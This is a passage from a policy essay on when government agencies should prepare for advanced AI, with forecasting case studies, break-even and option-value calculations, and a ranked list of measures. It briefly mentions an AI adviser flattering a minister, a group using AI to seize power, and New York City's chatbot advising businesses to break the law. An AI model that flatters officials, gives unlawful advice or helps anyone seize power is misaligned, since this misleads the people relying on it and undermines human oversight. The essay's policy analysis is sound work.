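Computer chips are the best-measured part of Kurzweil's forecast. One physical dimension of a chip is its gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. The gate pitch was 260 nanometres in the "90-nanometre" process that Intel introduced in late 2002, according to WikiChip. It was 45 nanometres in the "3-nanometre" process that the Taiwanese company TSMC had in mass production by 2023, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). The gate pitch therefore shrank by a factor of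 5.8 in about twenty years. At Kurzweil's rate, it would have shrunk to about 8 nanometres.

The names of the two processes, 90 and 3, differ by a factor of 30, almost exactly what he forecast. But as the engineering journalist Samuel Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, explains, these names stopped matching the sizes of most critical features long ago. A judge who scored the forecast by the names would call it a triumph, and one who used a ruler would find that lengths took about eight years to halve instead of four. (Gate pitch is only one dimension, and Kurzweil was also talking about mechanical devices, which it does not measure.)

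His larger promises have not come true. No factory turns software into any product for pennies per pound, and people still age. Self-replicating nanomachines have not caused a disaster either. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* lists COVID-19 vaccines, home tests for the virus, and better semiconductors among the results of nanotechnology.

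The federal nanotechnology programme has cost nearly $47 billion since 2001, including the 2026 request, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Its funding for social and safety questions falls under "responsible development".

| Fiscal year | Whole programme | Responsible development | Share |
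|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $2,248.3 million | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimated | $2,122.4 million | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026, proposed | $1,449.1 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

Colvin's 5% would have come to $112 million in 2024, twice the actual figure. The 2026 proposal would also end nanotechnology spending by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which put $10.5 million into responsible development in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes that many provisions of the 2003 Act have no end date, but that its spending authorisations ran only to 2008. A duty to consider social effects can therefore stay in law while its funding shrinks.

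The shared laboratories have lasted better. Thousands of researchers from universities and companies use their instruments, cleanrooms and specialist staff every year, and the work now includes quantum devices and new kinds of chip. The National Academies recommend rebuilding the whole programme around these facilities, many of which are ageing and short of money for maintenance. In 2023 the President's science advisers recommended ending or substantially revising the Act, and the Academies recommended revising it. It is still unclear whether the $47 billion was well spent, since chipmakers had strong reasons of their own to shrink transistors.

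### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that would understand language, translate it and give expert advice. The planners chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. They wanted parallel machines that could draw 100 million to a billion inferences per second, when an ordinary workstation could draw about 100,000.

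The ministry set up a central laboratory, ICOT, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, and the large electronics companies lent it their researchers. Other governments took the forecast seriously too. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, urged the United States to respond. The Pentagon's research agency responded to the Japanese project with its own Strategic Computing programme, on which it spent about $1 billion over the next decade, more than twice what Japan spent.

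By 1992 ICOT had working prototypes, the largest with 512 processors, together with an operating system and some trial applications. One application, an early decision-support system for lawyers, analysed cases by comparing them with statutes and precedents. But the machines fell far short of the original hopes for conversation and translation, and industry did not want them. The *New York Times* reported in June 1992 that the government had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. A follow-on project then moved the software onto ordinary workstations.

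The special hardware had to stay faster than ordinary computers, which were improving quickly without any help from the project. On the desktop price series that Tuomi quotes, the same money bought about 14 times as much computer in 1992 as in 1982. The method was a bigger problem, because experts could write rules for a narrow subject, but nobody managed to write enough to cover everyday language and common sense.

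Computers that converse, translate and give advice did arrive, about thirty years after the project ended. They learn from huge numbers of examples instead of relying on handwritten rules. The planners were also right that such systems would need many processors working at once, although today's AI chips do arithmetic, not logical inference. These correct predictions were of little use to a company that owned an inference machine in 1992. The researchers took their experience of parallel computing back to their companies, where its value is hard to trace.

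### Paying hospitals to keep electronic records

The forecast behind the American health records programme was about the benefits of electronic records rather than the arrival of a new technology, because the records were already on sale and most hospitals had not bought them. In 2005 Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, estimated that widespread use could eventually save more than $81 billion a year through greater efficiency.

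Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009 as part of that year's economic stimulus. Doctors could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare, the public insurance for older people, or $63,750 through Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. Hospitals could receive millions. To qualify, doctors and hospitals had to show "meaningful use" of a system rather than just buy one, and from the first stage this included running at least one decision-support rule. From 2015 Medicare also cut its payments to those who had not complied. The government eventually paid out more than $35 billion in incentives.

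Adoption rose quickly, as the hospital figures in the previous section showed. By 2021, according to federal data, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors had a certified system. Some of this adoption would have happened without the payments. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha estimated how much in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017) by comparing general hospitals, which could receive the payments, with hospitals that could not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals.

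| Hospitals | Yearly rise in adoption, 2008–2010 | Yearly rise, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Not eligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

After allowing for the faster growth among ineligible hospitals, they credited the programme with about 7.9 percentage points a year, or about 40 points over five years. This was a little over half of the later growth. The comparison is imperfect because ineligible hospitals, such as psychiatric ones, may have had less use for the available systems, but the evidence of the programme's effect is far better than in the other two cases.

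The savings, however, had not appeared by 2013. Two RAND researchers, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, blamed slow adoption, systems that were awkward to use and could not exchange data, and hospitals that had not reorganised their work. Factory owners had likewise failed to reorganise their work when they adopted electric motors. Congress had to pass another law in 2016 to stop software suppliers and hospitals from blocking the exchange of records.

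Electronic health records may have benefited patients after a delay. Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) studied deaths within 30 days of admission at American hospitals between 2008 and 2013. For each electronic function a hospital already had at the start, such as ordering drugs by computer, its death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher. The rate then fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions, so the initial disadvantage disappeared in a little over a year. Hospitals that adopt early differ in other ways, so the records may not have caused the whole change. But we would expect this pattern if staff need time to learn a system, and it suggests that an institution should not judge a new tool by its first few months.

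Later decision support also built on the records. Most of the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled tested prompts inside electronic records, and a language model can check a patient's history only if somebody has put it into a computer. Congress was able to fund the records in 2009 even though it could not have written a specification for such a model.

### General groundwork against particular designs

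Each programme combined general groundwork with commitments to a particular design, so the two can be compared within the same programme.

| Programme | Approximate cost | Still useful later | Little used later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, from 2001 | $47 billion | Shared laboratories, specialist staff, a research network | Plans for self-replicating machines |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | $0.4 billion | Researchers' experience of parallel computing | Inference machines and their software |
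| Health records, from 2009 | $35 billion | Patient data in electronic form | Early systems that could not exchange data |

In all three cases, the general groundwork lasted better. Microscopes, trained people and patient data remained useful when the forecast was wrong or incomplete, while an inference machine depended on one theory of intelligence being right. But even general groundwork involves design choices. With health records, Congress paid hospitals to store data electronically before making sure that their systems could share it, and then spent years trying to fix this.

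A programme that lasted longer was not necessarily worth the money. The Fifth Generation project cost about 1% as much as either of the other programmes, before adjusting for inflation. For the price of the health records programme, a government could have funded dozens of failed projects of that size, and one success might have paid for them all. None of the three programmes has a good enough estimate of its total benefits to show whether it was worth the money.

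Three cases chosen after their outcomes were known are also weak evidence for a general rule. If a coin toss decided whether general or specific preparations lasted longer, the general ones would still last longer in all three cases one time in eight. Cases that point the other way are easy to find. England's National Health Service began a national programme for electronic records in 2002, and in 2011 the government decided to dismantle it after spending billions of pounds. The American military chose a particular design for satellite navigation in 1973, and billions of people now use GPS.

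The programmes also differed in purpose. One mainly funded research, another tried to build a new type of computer, and the third subsidised a product already on sale. None prepared a ministry to take advice from a machine. The health records programme comes closest because it changed how existing institutions worked, but it dealt with a known product and had more money than most ministries could expect.

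The hardest problem is knowing in advance which preparations are general. The Fifth Generation planners made a narrow bet on logic programming, but they regarded it as the common foundation for every kind of intelligent computer, and in 1982 many experts would have agreed. It is more practical to check whether a preparation has willing users before the expected technology arrives. Researchers wanted the nanotechnology laboratories for work they were already doing, whereas Japanese companies saw little use for an inference machine if the intelligent software never came. The health records passed this check less clearly, since many hospitals bought them only when the government paid.

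## Deciding whether to prepare now or wait

An institution that prepares early spends money sooner and knows less about what it is preparing for. If it waits, it may go years without a useful system while it catches up. Accelerating technology affects this choice mainly by giving institutions less warning before such a system arrives.

### What acceleration adds

Suppose a ministry defines a clear sign as systems reaching a tenth of the ability it needs. If that ability doubles every year, the remaining tenfold rise takes about 3.3 years (log₂ 10). If it instead grows linearly from zero and reaches the needed level in year 20, it passes one-tenth in year 2, leaving the ministry 18 years. The table assumes a lead time of five years.

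| Growth | Arrival | Clear sign | Warning time | Latest start | Delay if the ministry waits for the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Year 20 | Year 2 | 18 years | Year 15 | None |
| Doubling yearly | Year 20 | Year 16.7 | 3.3 years | Year 15 | 1.7 years |
| Linear | Year 4 | Year 0.4 | 3.6 years | A year ago | 1.4 years |
| Doubling yearly | Year 4 | Year 0.7 | 3.3 years | A year ago | 1.7 years |

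The latest start date is the arrival date minus the lead time, whatever the shape of the progress curve. A ministry therefore has good reason to start today if steady progress will bring the systems in year 4, but not if rapid doubling will bring them in year 20. The curve does affect how much evidence the ministry will have if it waits until year 15 to prepare for an arrival in year 20. With linear progress, systems will have 75% of the needed ability by then. With doubling, they will have only 3%, so the ministry would have to rely on a forecast when it starts.

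The ministry could look for an earlier sign, but this soon becomes impractical. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every four months. At that pace, AI would go from a tenth of the needed level to the full level in 13 months. To get 42 months' warning, enough for the fastest version of the sample purchase worked out earlier, the ministry would have to act when systems had about 1/1,400 of the needed ability. If it needs AI that can do a month of a person's work, that means acting when AI can do about seven minutes' worth. Few finance ministries would release money on that evidence, and many trends that look promising at such an early stage flatten out.

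### A break-even calculation

Suppose starting early would cost an agency an extra $20 million, whether or not the expected system arrives. If the agency waits for a clear sign and the system does arrive, it will be unprepared for three years and miss savings of $50 million a year. Starting early is then worth the money if the chance of arrival in the planning period is above 20/150, or about 13%. If half of the preparation turns out to be obsolete, early preparation saves only $75 million, and the chance has to be above about 27%.

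In general, the break-even probability is

p = C / (k × B × (L − W))

where C is the extra cost of starting early, k is the share of the preparation that is still useful, B is the yearly saving, L is the lead time and W is the warning time. If W is as long as L, the agency loses nothing by waiting and no probability of arrival can justify an early start. The next table keeps the cost and savings of the example, assumes that nothing becomes obsolete, and varies the two times.

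| Lead time | Warning time 18 years | Warning time 3.3 years | Warning time 1.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | Wait | Wait | 17% |
| 5 years | Wait | 24% | 10% |
| 6.5 years | Wait | 13% | 7% |

(With a lead time of 3.5 years and a warning time of 3.3, waiting leaves the agency unprepared for about two months, which costs less than $20 million.)

Doubling the cost doubles the break-even probability, and doubling the yearly saving halves it, so the least certain input creates the most uncertainty in the result. The agency can probably estimate its costs to within a factor of two, which puts the break-even probability between 7% and 27%. The yearly saving is far less certain, because in the clinical trials decision support improved what staff did much more than it improved patients' health. If preparation saves $10 million a year instead of $50 million, the break-even probability rises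 to 67%. If it saves less than about $7 million a year, starting early can never pay for itself.

The gap between lead time and warning time is also easy to get wrong, because it is the difference between two estimates. If the agency's lead time is 6.5 years, give or take 20%, its unprepared period could last from 1.9 to 4.5 years.

The spring 2026 panel's answers implied a roughly 20% chance that a much more demanding kind of AI would arrive by 2039. This is between the 13% and 27% thresholds, so the choice could depend on how much of the preparation lasts. Upkeep also affects the choice. If an agency prepares early and then spends $2 million a year for ten years keeping its staff and rules up to date, its extra cost doubles, which also raises the threshold to 27%.

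### Reasons to wait

Later tools may do the same work better. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour early preparation but accept this point in their Forethought paper. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, they say, there is little to gain from searching for drug candidates by hand today, because the AI's results will soon far exceed the earlier ones. Likewise, a ministry that pays people to summarise its archives now might find in 2030 that a system can do the whole job in days.

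Companies may also build the tools anyway. 80,000 Hours admits that this objection to its own advice is partly right, but replies that markets leave gaps and that products can lag far behind the methods they use. Traders will pay for forecasts of prices, for example, but other forecasts and help with ethical reasoning attract much less commercial demand. Researchers had shown by the mid-2000s that the technology behind the mRNA vaccines worked, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. Both replies are about the supply of tools, which is only part of an institution's problem. A ministry that buys a forecasting system still needs legal authority to use it on confidential files and officials who know when to overrule it, neither of which a company can sell.

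Early choices can lock in mistakes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The US Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run behind one of the best reasoning models. Had the bill passed, the legislature would have had to pass another law to correct the threshold.

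Waiting should also bring better information. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that people see distant threats less clearly than near ones. Someone who spends ten years preparing for a distant threat may learn that it was the wrong threat, that another part of it mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades early.

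Ord also identified work that benefits from an early start. The sooner an organisation learns that it is heading in the wrong direction, the more the discovery helps. New skills are useful for longer if people learn them early, and money or supporters gained early can multiply. He thought it plausible that effort spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value early on as later. Nearsightedness is least of a problem for general resources such as money, influence and advocates, because their owner can use them for whatever turns out to matter.

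Ord's last reason for starting early is that some jobs have steps that must be done in order, as a builder has to finish each storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure of this reason because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. But it may be the strongest reason for a government agency. In the sample purchase, the steps that had to be done in order took 3.5 to 6.5 years, and the agency could not do them all at once by hiring more people.

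Ord's advice also depended on when he gave it. Experts surveyed at the time gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he proposed about a decade of general groundwork, followed by more of the specific research. That decade has passed, and in *Broad Timelines* (2026) his median year for transformative AI is 2038. He means AI that would at least double the rate of scientific and technological progress. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will help, is a weaker reason to wait now that the event is about twelve years away instead of more than twenty-five.

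### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of choosing when to act. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, change has become slow and expensive.

The dilemma counts against acting late as much as against acting early, so it can't settle whether to prepare now or wait. Collingridge's answer was to make mistakes less damaging. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that he advised keeping several technical options available, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably if the plan proves wrong, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. They add that later writers have often cited the dilemma but engaged much less with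 the rest of his work.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience and found that it is real but often manageable. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in familiar ways. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before car makers had to clean them up, but regulators understood exhaust gases and eventually caught up. The risks of nuclear power and aviation were poorly understood but well controlled, because a limited number of competent organisations ran systems with several layers of backup. Regulators struggled most when a technology caused harm in a way scientists had only just discovered, as with the gases that damage the ozone layer, when the effects depended on how people behaved, or when the technology was hard to define, a category in which the article includes AI.

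Advanced decision-support systems belong partly with the easy cases and partly with the hard ones. Some of their failures are already familiar, such as the harmful recommendations that Kenyan clinicians copied into their final notes. The effect of years of good advice on officials' own judgment depends on how people behave, and nobody can test it in advance. But an agency has more control over its own tools than a government has over an industry, and it can end a pilot within weeks. The second half of the dilemma starts to apply once the agency has no staff left who could do the work without the system.

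### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose the chance of arrival in the earlier example is 20%. Starting now is worth 0.2 × 150 − 20, or $10 million on average. Suppose also that the agency will learn for certain in a year whether the system is coming. If it waits, it loses one of the three years of savings but spends the $20 million only if the system is coming. Waiting is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20), or $16 million on average. Starting now is the better choice only if the chance of arrival exceeds 29%, compared with 13% without the option to wait.

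The agency could also divide the work. Suppose spending $5 million now on the slowest steps, such as putting its data in order, lets it do the remaining $15 million of work a year later without losing any of the savings. The table compares the three plans when the coming year's evidence is perfect and when it is right four times out of five.

| Plan | Average value, perfect evidence | Average value, evidence right 80% of the time |
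|---|---|---|
| Start everything now | $10 million | $10 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | $16 million | $9.6 million |
| Do the slow steps now, decide on the rest in a year | $22 million | $14.2 million |

The case for pure waiting therefore depends on good evidence arriving soon, and Ord doubts that it will. In *Broad Timelines* he says the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible. He says an official who treats this uncertainty as permission to pick a convenient date is like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. One of the common mistakes listed in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, is treating "we don't know" as a reason to carry on as usual. Ord gives these warnings even though, according to his interviewer,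 Wiblin, he thinks human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

He may be too pessimistic about the evidence. Another year of capability scores should be enough to tell whether AI progress sped up permanently in autumn 2026. However, those scores would be weak evidence of whether the advice a ministry needs is improving at the same rate. An informative but often wrong forecast, like the kind in the last column, looks more realistic than a perfect one.

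Slow projects can still be worth starting now. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving first. That risk reduces the book's expected value by a fifth, and the same calculation applies to a five-year preparation. Slow projects may even have an advantage, since they are worth the most if AI arrives late, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out. Backing today's leading companies is worth the most if AI arrives early, because others may have overtaken them by the 2030s. An agency that designs its preparations around one current supplier is making a similar bet that AI will arrive early.

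### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave for future superintelligent AI to solve, and they are willing to leave many. For instance, they see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late in a period of fast progress, though they would like a few people to become experts in it. They then describe the conditions under which waiting goes wrong.

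One reason not to wait is that AI may cause problems before it is capable enough to help solve them. For example, it could disrupt public debate before anyone has AI good enough to manage the disruption. A group that used moderately capable AI to seize power would also control the stronger systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to undo the seizure.

Waiting also fails if the chance to act disappears first. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major agreement on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it loses that reason to share. New treaties and institutions can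 take years to negotiate, and people need time to learn, however good the AI is.

Finally, some early work determines when good advice becomes usable and who gets it. Purchasing rules, privacy concerns or distrust could keep officials from using the best AI at a critical moment. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that governments could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for their loyalty, shared ideology or personal acquaintance. An AI adviser could flatter a minister or challenge the minister's assumptions. The standards that developers set now for this behavior may carry over to much stronger systems.

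Most of these examples concern the fate of countries, but they suggest a test that also works for a single agency. The agency can put off work that a later system could do for it, such as writing summaries or building a specialised model, but not steps that take a fixed amount of time or need someone else's consent, such as getting a legislature's approval, because a more capable system couldn't speed those up.

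### Insurance and rushed adoption

MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started. They say that many preparations cost little if the fast progress never happens. If the cost is that low, the break-even formula supports preparing early without the analogy. With an extra cost of $2 million instead of $20 million, the agency in the example should start early if the chance of arrival is above 1.3%.

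The insurance analogy is useful only when the loss would be ruinous. Homeowners pay insurers more than their expected loss because they could not afford to rebuild. At a 10% chance of arrival, the agency's expected saving from preparing is $15 million, less than the $20 million cost, so a national government, which can absorb a $150 million loss, should wait. A small public hospital that would have to close after such a loss might sensibly pay the extra. Unlike an insurance policy, preparation has no guaranteed payout, because some of the preparation may be obsolete by the time the systems arrive.

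Vaintrob argues that waiting makes a dangerous rush more likely. An agency that adopts AI gradually can train its own experts, test each system, improve its safeguards and use the early savings to pay for more of this work. An agency that has done little when a crisis comes or a new administration demands results will be tempted to cut corners. She also expects fewer companies to control the best systems by then, which may leave the government with less bargaining power. The systems will also be more capable, and so more dangerous to use untested.

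In the example, a rush that shortened the unprepared period from three years to one would save $100 million, but a 25% chance of a $400 million failure would cancel that saving. Rushing doesn't always end badly, though. Many organisations hurried their meetings online in 2020, and mistakes in video calls were rarely serious. Vaintrob's argument is strongest for systems whose errors could do great harm, such as those that screen benefit claims or defend computer networks. She also concedes that, even after a steady start, officials who get used to AI may stop noticing its risks or want to automate more than the government can safely handle.

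### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock apply this kind of reasoning to AI regulation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Clark (2026) presents the idea in *Import AI 456* as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

Their argument rests on four assumptions. AI might bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or which risks it will create. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. Building the necessary capacity will take years, because experts are scarce and secure channels for sensitive information are slow to set up. Given these assumptions, they want governments to start by collecting information and hiring people, which would place little burden on companies. They say a US reporting rule proposed under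 President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

This resembles the $5 million plan in the example, where the agency pays a little now so it can act quickly later. It is also useful to people who disagree about what AI will do. Winter and Bullock admit that most of the preparation will be redundant if progress stops, and that preparation alone will not be enough if a serious danger appears.

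They call for elected politicians to oversee regulators, in response to the objection that regulators with new powers will look for excuses to use them. This oversight doesn't help if the politicians themselves abuse the powers. The proposal leaves out wider emergency powers because of this risk. It cites the US government's dispute with Anthropic as a sign of how officials can turn such powers against a domestic company, and says this old problem has no complete solution.

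The "radical" part is weaker. Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the money, work and political support that governments put into keeping their options open. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify it a thousand times over. But whether it would depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a good outcome is worth $100 trillion, about a year of world output, and a measure costs $1 billion. If the measure has a 5% chance of working, it breaks even if success would raise the probability of the good outcome by 0.02 percentage points. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to raise that probability by 20 points. An increase of 0.02 points is plausible for a well-chosen programme, but 20 points is hard to believe for almost any programme.

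Governments also have limited expertise and political support, and using either on one measure leaves less for others. They have to maintain their ability to act later, because staff leave and knowledge goes out of date. An agency that wants better advice for its inspectors should be especially careful about borrowing this argument, because the future of civilisation does not depend on its inspections. It can still take small steps now to keep a choice open.

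### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Critics of this kind of calculation say it would justify spending any amount on anything, so long as someone can describe a terrible enough disaster. They are right about the arithmetic. If the possible loss is $1 quadrillion, several times the world's yearly output, a one-in-50-million chance of preventing it is enough to justify the agency's $20 million. Nobody can tell that chance from one in 50 billion, at which the same spending would be worth only a thousandth of its cost.

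At such tiny probabilities, the agency would also have to count the chance that its preparations cause the disaster. Vaintrob lists ways this could happen, such as other countries seeing American adoption of AI as a threat and speeding up their own, or someone taking control of the government's systems. A one-in-50-million chance that preparing causes the loss would cancel the benefit completely. Winter and Bullock reply similarly to people who would restrict AI because of its most extreme risks, pointing out that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They apply this reasoning less strictly to their own claim about almost unlimited spending, although they do warn against measures that could backfire.

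Nuclear power shows that too much caution can also cause deaths. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the expected deaths from Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, at about 4,000, and the deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States at 13,200 in 2010 alone. Winter and Bullock believe that overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths by keeping dirtier fuels in use, a harm people would miss if they looked only at the chance of a meltdown.

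The objection therefore refutes the claim that any expense is justified, but not the ordinary case for preparing, which needed a 13% chance of a $150 million saving. An agency can separate the two arguments by doing the calculation first with only the losses it can document, and then again with the catastrophe included. If early preparation is worth its cost only when the catastrophe is included, the result depends on a probability that nobody can estimate, and the agency should at least ask whether the same money would reduce the risk of that catastrophe more if spent elsewhere.

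## Choosing preparations and the signals for changing them

The break-even calculation treated preparation as a single purchase, but an agency can choose among many smaller measures, some of which it would want however AI develops. To find those, it can ask what each measure costs, whether it is reversible, and whether it would still be useful if progress turned out steady.

Writers who disagree about AI apply similar tests to policy. Fist and colleagues want US policy on automated AI research to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never appear. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They reject probability estimates for AI catastrophes because there are no similar past cases or precise models to base them on. The chance of arrival in the break-even calculation is also a forecaster's judgment,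 so a measure that is worthwhile without relying on that estimate has an advantage.

### The measures in order of priority

| Rank | Measure | Cost | Can the agency undo it? | Value if progress is steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules on who may rely on advice for what | Very low | Within weeks | High |
| 2 | Limited trials | Low | Within weeks | High |
| 3 | Staff skills | Moderate | Mostly, since people can change jobs | High |
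| 4 | Independent testing | High alone, moderate if shared | Yes | High |
| 5 | Usable data | High | Not fully, but it rarely needs to | High |
| 6 | Faster purchasing rules | Low in money, high in effort | Slowly | Moderate |
| 7 | Emergency teams | Low while on standby | Yes | Low without a crisis |
| 8 | The agency's own AI computers | High | Only by selling at a loss | Low |

These ratings are rough, and the order would differ for an agency with excellent data or no technical staff. A preparation with a low rank may still need to start early. Putting data in order, for example, ranks fifth because of its cost but takes a long time.

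Rules on relying on AI come first because officials already consult chatbots, with or without permission. Vaintrob wants agencies to separate low-risk from high-risk uses according to the task, the system and the data, and to agree in advance what happens when someone crosses a "red line". Narayanan and Kapoor warn against assigning risk levels to whole subjects. A benefits office may use AI both to read scanned forms and to decide claims, and labelling all its work "high-risk" puts the same burden on both. A better rule specifies the task and the person. For example, a caseworker may use an AI summary after checking it against the file, but only a lawyer may pass on an AI's legal opinion.

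Trials show whether such rules work. New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the city had evidently not tested it enough. A trial with a few dozen informed staff would probably have caught the illegal advice at little cost.

Vaintrob recommends paying specialists more, speeding up hiring and vetting, and training existing employees. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their Forethought paper, add that government hiring often rejects skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. Narayanan and Kapoor describe training as a complement to automation, meaning that it becomes more valuable as automation spreads.

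Few agencies can afford to test AI models entirely on their own. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI, at least $84 million a year. An earlier version of their proposal paired that budget with 184 staff, or about $457,000 per person. Agencies can share a body like this, but each still needs its own test questions, because a general evaluator won't know what makes a good answer about, for example, rail subsidies.

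Vaintrob advises joining up scattered records, giving chief data officers enough resources and controlling what each AI system can see. The health records programme suggests that systems should exchange data from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that good data and well-defined questions also make AI useful in a field sooner.

For purchasing, Vaintrob proposes standard contract terms, a fast track for systems that have already passed checks, and approvals that carry over from one agency to another. In the sample timetable, reusing another agency's security approval would cut about a seventh of the total, or 6 to 12 months out of 42 to 78. MacAskill and Moorhouse complained in 2025 that civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. But Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that a recent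 executive order now gives parts of the US government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

Vaintrob's emergency teams would be made up of outside experts, with tested tools and written procedures, whom agencies could borrow at short notice. A critic of her paper liked the idea but asked in which crises such a team could prevent a catastrophe. Until someone answers that, a list of names, a standing secondment agreement and a yearly exercise are probably enough. However fast technology advances, agencies should also keep staff who can take over if an automated system fails.

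Computers come last because they become outdated quickly. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, the same money will buy 3.3 times as much computing in three years. An agency should usually rent computers unless its data are too sensitive to leave the building.

### Where the camps agree

The *AI 2027* scenario predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade or so, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this. In a joint article published in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides nevertheless agreed that governments need their own technical experts, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced systems, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over government decisions. None of them would be very surprised if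 AI still failed at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, Vaintrob, and Fist and colleagues all want more technical expertise in government too, so it is the safest preparation on the list for a minister who cannot tell which camp is right.

The camps differ over measures that reduce one danger and increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals for resilience into four groups and call the first three "no regret". These cover protecting democratic institutions, building technical and institutional capacity, and defences such as early warning systems and incident reports. The fourth group includes freely downloadable models and several competing regulators. These would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to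 change course. They doubt that compromise would work, because even a partial version of a policy that reduces one danger may increase the other.

They also treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Governments should fund research on how people actually misuse AI, monitor its failures, and count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits, so that even a trial with disappointing results is considered useful.

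In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a step drastic if it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, places the burden on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it needs to be. Nothing in the table needs any of them, although an emergency team could end up bypassing normal lawmaking if a government let it ignore the usual rules.

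The essay also acknowledges that the main weakness of resilience is that it depends on many public bodies doing their ordinary work well. Both camps want transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on any of them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by members of the AI 2027 team, attributes another view to Narayanan and Kapoor, that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate, and disputes it. For an agency, this disagreement matters mostly for emergency teams, since the measures ranked above them are already useful.

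### Ways to prepare badly

An agency can become dependent on a few suppliers. One critic of Vaintrob's paper compared AI to Microsoft Office, which is so embedded in government that officials would hesitate to ban it even if it proved dangerous. Ministers who rely on an AI company's product might be just as reluctant to regulate the company. Vaintrob replied that the company's influence would be even greater if the government had no experts of its own or only one supplier. Her paper suggests separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it. An agency can also run its test questions on a second supplier's model every year and record how long switching would take.

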